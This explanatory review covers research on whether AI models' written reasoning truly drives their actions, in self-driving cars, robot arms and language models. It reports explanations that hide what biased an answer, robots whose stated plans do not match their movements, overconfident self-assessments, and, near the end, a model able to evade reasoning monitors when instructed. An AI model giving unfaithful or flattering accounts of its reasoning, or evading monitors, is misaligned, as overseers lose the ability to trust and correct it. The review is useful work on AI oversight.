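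In a further test, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that the model had given as a reason. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, so the reasoning did depend on the camera images. But the route did not always match the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its route hardly changed. They don't report how often this happened.

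### Three results for one model

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that reasoning had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's routes. The researchers inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the routes were nearly identical.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Reasoning Helps Action* that the same model's reasoning did affect its driving. They trained a separate program to monitor the reasoning as the model wrote it and steer it away from likely errors. The share of correct reasoning, as judged by another AI model, rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. They left the driving model unchanged, so the steered text must have caused any consistent change in the driving.

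Over 888 simulated drives, the car's largest deviation from the reference route fell on average from 28.0 to 26.4 metres, a statistically significant drop. The collision rate fell from 16.2 to 15.3 per cent, which could be chance. Karnik and colleagues emphasise a bigger improvement on 300 difficult drives, where collisions fell by 30 per cent. But they had selected these drives because the unsteered car strayed far from the route, and the unsteered car would probably have strayed less on a second run too. On the other 588 drives, the average deviation rose from about 8.0 to 9.5 metres, as calculated from the published figures.

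The text on the difficult drives included more than twice as many statements about braking, and the car's total slowing after such statements nearly tripled. In one scene, the model's original reasoning called for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted reasoning that called for a stop, the car slowed.

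These results suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning has a modest influence on its driving. *CausalDriveBench* may have found no influence because its inserted reasoning often conflicted with the scene, and such text might not affect a network that has clear images. Karnik's corrections, by contrast, agreed with the images.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports an earlier test in which removing the reasoning had little effect on how well driving models planned, while removing information about the car's own motion and navigation had a large effect. The paper proposes that reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. However, Manalu and colleagues point out that the test compared models trained with reasoning to models trained without it, so it could not show whether a particular model used the reasoning it had written.

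### When a robot arm needs its own text

Karnik and colleagues got a different result with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Most of its reasoning stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved as stated in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and did not noticeably move in 76.1 per cent. Some of the cases without movement may not be real mismatches, since the arm may still be approaching an object when the model writes that it will grasp it, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

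Correcting the reasoning hardly affected the success rate, which went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent of 1,509 attempts. In a separate test of 100 attempts per condition, the arm succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 times with accurate reasoning, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with none. Replacing the text with gibberish did change about a fifth of the gripper's commands, but the changes had no clear relation to what the text meant.

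In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and found that its text could strongly affect its actions. They used ten tasks, such as turning on a stove, all set in the same scene so that the images alone could not show which task to do. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both. To pair a wrong instruction with correct reasoning, they reused the reasoning the model had written when given the right instruction.

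| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

With the same wrong instruction, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks. The reasoning was the only input that named the right object, so the arm must have been using it. Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that success would be within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. It fell 38 points short, so the instruction probably still strongly influenced the arm.

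The two studies are compatible if the network uses its text mainly for information it can't get elsewhere. Karnik's robot had a correct instruction and could see the objects, so it could often do without the text. In Trinh's other sets of tasks, where the images narrowed down the goal, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. An explanation from this robot might therefore be a fair guide to which object it is targeting, but a poor guide to what its gripper is about to do. The studies also edited the text differently. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name, while Karnik and colleagues changed one type of claim at a time.

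### Consistent words and missed movements

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that plans to pick up a can of soup but grasps the cream cheese. The paper calls this a lack of faithfulness, meaning that the outcome did not match the stated plan. The plan could still be faithful in the sense used so far if it guided the movement and the arm was clumsy. An onlooker would then be misled about what the robot could do but not about what it was trying to do.

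To fix this, they had the robot generate up to ten possible movements, simulate each one, and carry out one whose result, according to another AI model, matched the plan. On familiar tasks, this robot succeeded 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The procedure gives the plan a causal role it might otherwise lack, because the robot would choose a different movement if the plan were different.

Researchers can also train a model to make its words and actions agree. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, built a critic that checks each link from the scene to the description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the route. They rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. On scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of its outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for accurate routes.

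Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not establish it. A network could choose its route directly from the images and learn to write a justification that fits the route. This kind of training could then make an explanation more convincing without tying it more closely to what caused the choice.

They also painted hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 driving scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard in its reasoning and responded suitably in only about five scenes (7.6 per cent), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in about three (4.6 per cent). The low rates matter more than the small difference between them, although they may be partly explained by the fact that none of the models had trained on artificial images. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

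### Influences that explanations leave out

Researchers had found similar gaps in language models that only answer questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions and lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 4.7 for Claude 1.0. The models' step-by-step explanations gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers. The researchers examined 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned what had biased the model.

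Later models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and checked how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. These are early 2025 models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

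The experiments show that an influence was present and that the text omitted it, but not whether the model had any internal record of the influence that it could have reported. A person may choose the first item on a shelf without knowing that its position mattered. If the same is true of a robot, asking it for a more honest explanation won't help, because it lacks access to the cause.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

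In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to test whether a model has access to information about itself that its observable behaviour does not reveal. They asked a model to predict features of its answer to a question it had not yet received, such as the second letter of its reply. They trained this model on facts about its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model's predictions relied only on its observable behaviour, the second model should have predicted the first model's answers just as well.

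Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, did so 31.8 per cent of the time after training on Llama's behaviour. This comparison is stricter than Mayne's, in which the outside explainers had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were explaining. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its self-predictions tended to change to match.

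The advantage was limited to simple tasks and did not extend to questions unlike those in the training. It also doesn't require access to the reasons for a reply. A model might work out its reply internally and then report the second letter, much as a person can predict how they would complete a proverb without knowing why it comes to mind. A robot with this ability could tell a nurse whether it would stop for a trolley, but its explanation for stopping could still be wrong.

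In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) looked for the same kind of advantage in 21 models and found none. They asked the models which sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences and words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Unlike Binder's models, these had not been trained to predict themselves, so the ability may need special training or be limited to certain tasks.

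### Planting a concept and asking about it

The influences in these tests all came from text that the model could read. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, instead planted one inside the network. In his method, concept injection, the researcher records the pattern of activity that a concept such as "all caps" produces, adds this pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept.

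Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of Lindsey's trials at the most effective injection strength and location, and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials without an injection. With 100 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, so a correct detection in an injection trial was at least six or seven times as likely as a false alarm in a control trial. A denial was much less informative. If half of all trials included an injection, about 44 per cent of denials would be wrong.

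The model sometimes reported an injection before writing anything about the injected concept. In those cases it can't have inferred the injection by reading its own output, so the reports are better evidence of access to an internal state than an accurate explanation would be. But Lindsey cautions that some details the model added to its correct reports, such as calling the thought overly intense, may have been embellishment prompted by the question.

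A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), told models that half the trials would be controls and scored detecting an injection separately from naming the injected concept. This matters because a strong injection could make a model more likely to mention the concept, or to answer yes to any question, without detecting anything. Both studies also warned the model that researchers might be altering its activity. A robot explaining an ordinary stop gets no such warning, and the cause of the stop may be much less distinct than an injected concept.

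Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, including Lindsey, also asked which internal states a model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they looked for patterns of activity that tend to affect what the model later writes. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their tool measures each pattern's average causal effect on the output across many contexts. It picks out concepts that the model can report and use in deliberate reasoning. Most of the model's processing is automatic and unavailable for either purpose.

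The name comes from a theory that information in the human brain becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many processes share. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the reportable set lies in a band of the network's middle layers. Whether the model can report something in this set is a separate question from whether that thing is conscious.

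The research was on language models, so applying it to robots is speculative. If robots' networks are organised in the same way, robots will be able to report only some of the causes of their actions. For example, a robot might have a reportable concept of "person ahead" but react automatically to a shadow. It could then explain why it stopped for a person, but only guess why it stopped for a shadow. Even when a model is ready to mention a concept, that concept may not be what produced its action.

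### Predicting success before acting

People asked Wachowiak's household robots about their abilities more often than about their reasons. A robot that answers with a probability of success may be overconfident, or it may be unable to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose it gives every delivery an 80 per cent chance and completes half of them. It is overconfident by 30 points, and its figures can't help a nurse choose what to send. If it gave short trips a 95 per cent chance and completed 65 per cent of them, and gave long trips 65 per cent and completed 35 per cent, it would still be overconfident by 30 points, but the nurse could learn to give it only the short trips.

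Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every language model they tested was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting this, although the Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Some models, but not all, became less overconfident after seeing examples of their own failures. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimated chances of success, so their poor decisions came mostly from overestimating those chances.

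*Blind Spots* (2026) gives more recent figures for models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The models estimated their chances of success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points.

A model's estimate of success can still be too high after the task is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model judging completed work predicted a 77 per cent success rate, but the true rate was 22 per cent. Asking models to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates, but the models were still overconfident.

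The size of the error also depends on difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Correcting a robot's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount would therefore make the estimates for easy tasks worse.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a language model in text-based simulated worlds, rewarding it for stating confidence that matched its results. The model learned to identify earlier which tasks it would fail, but it could not reliably tell which attempts at the same task would fail. The result is therefore limited evidence of privileged access, because an outsider with a record of past results could also learn that a certain task usually fails. To recognize that one attempt is failing when others at the same task succeeded, the model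 would need information about its present state. A nurse would want a robot to recognize this kind of failure halfway through a delivery.

### Reading a model's reasoning for warning signs

Developers also read models' written reasoning, often with the help of another model, to detect unwanted behaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. A model's reasoning can omit many influences and still be monitorable, as long as it reveals the plans a monitor is looking for.

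OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship language model, reports that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. This finding comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it is evidence that the model can do this, not of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

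The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. A more capable model can therefore be harder to understand from its own reasoning than the one it replaces. Developers who rely on a robot's stated reasoning would need to repeat their tests whenever they update its model.
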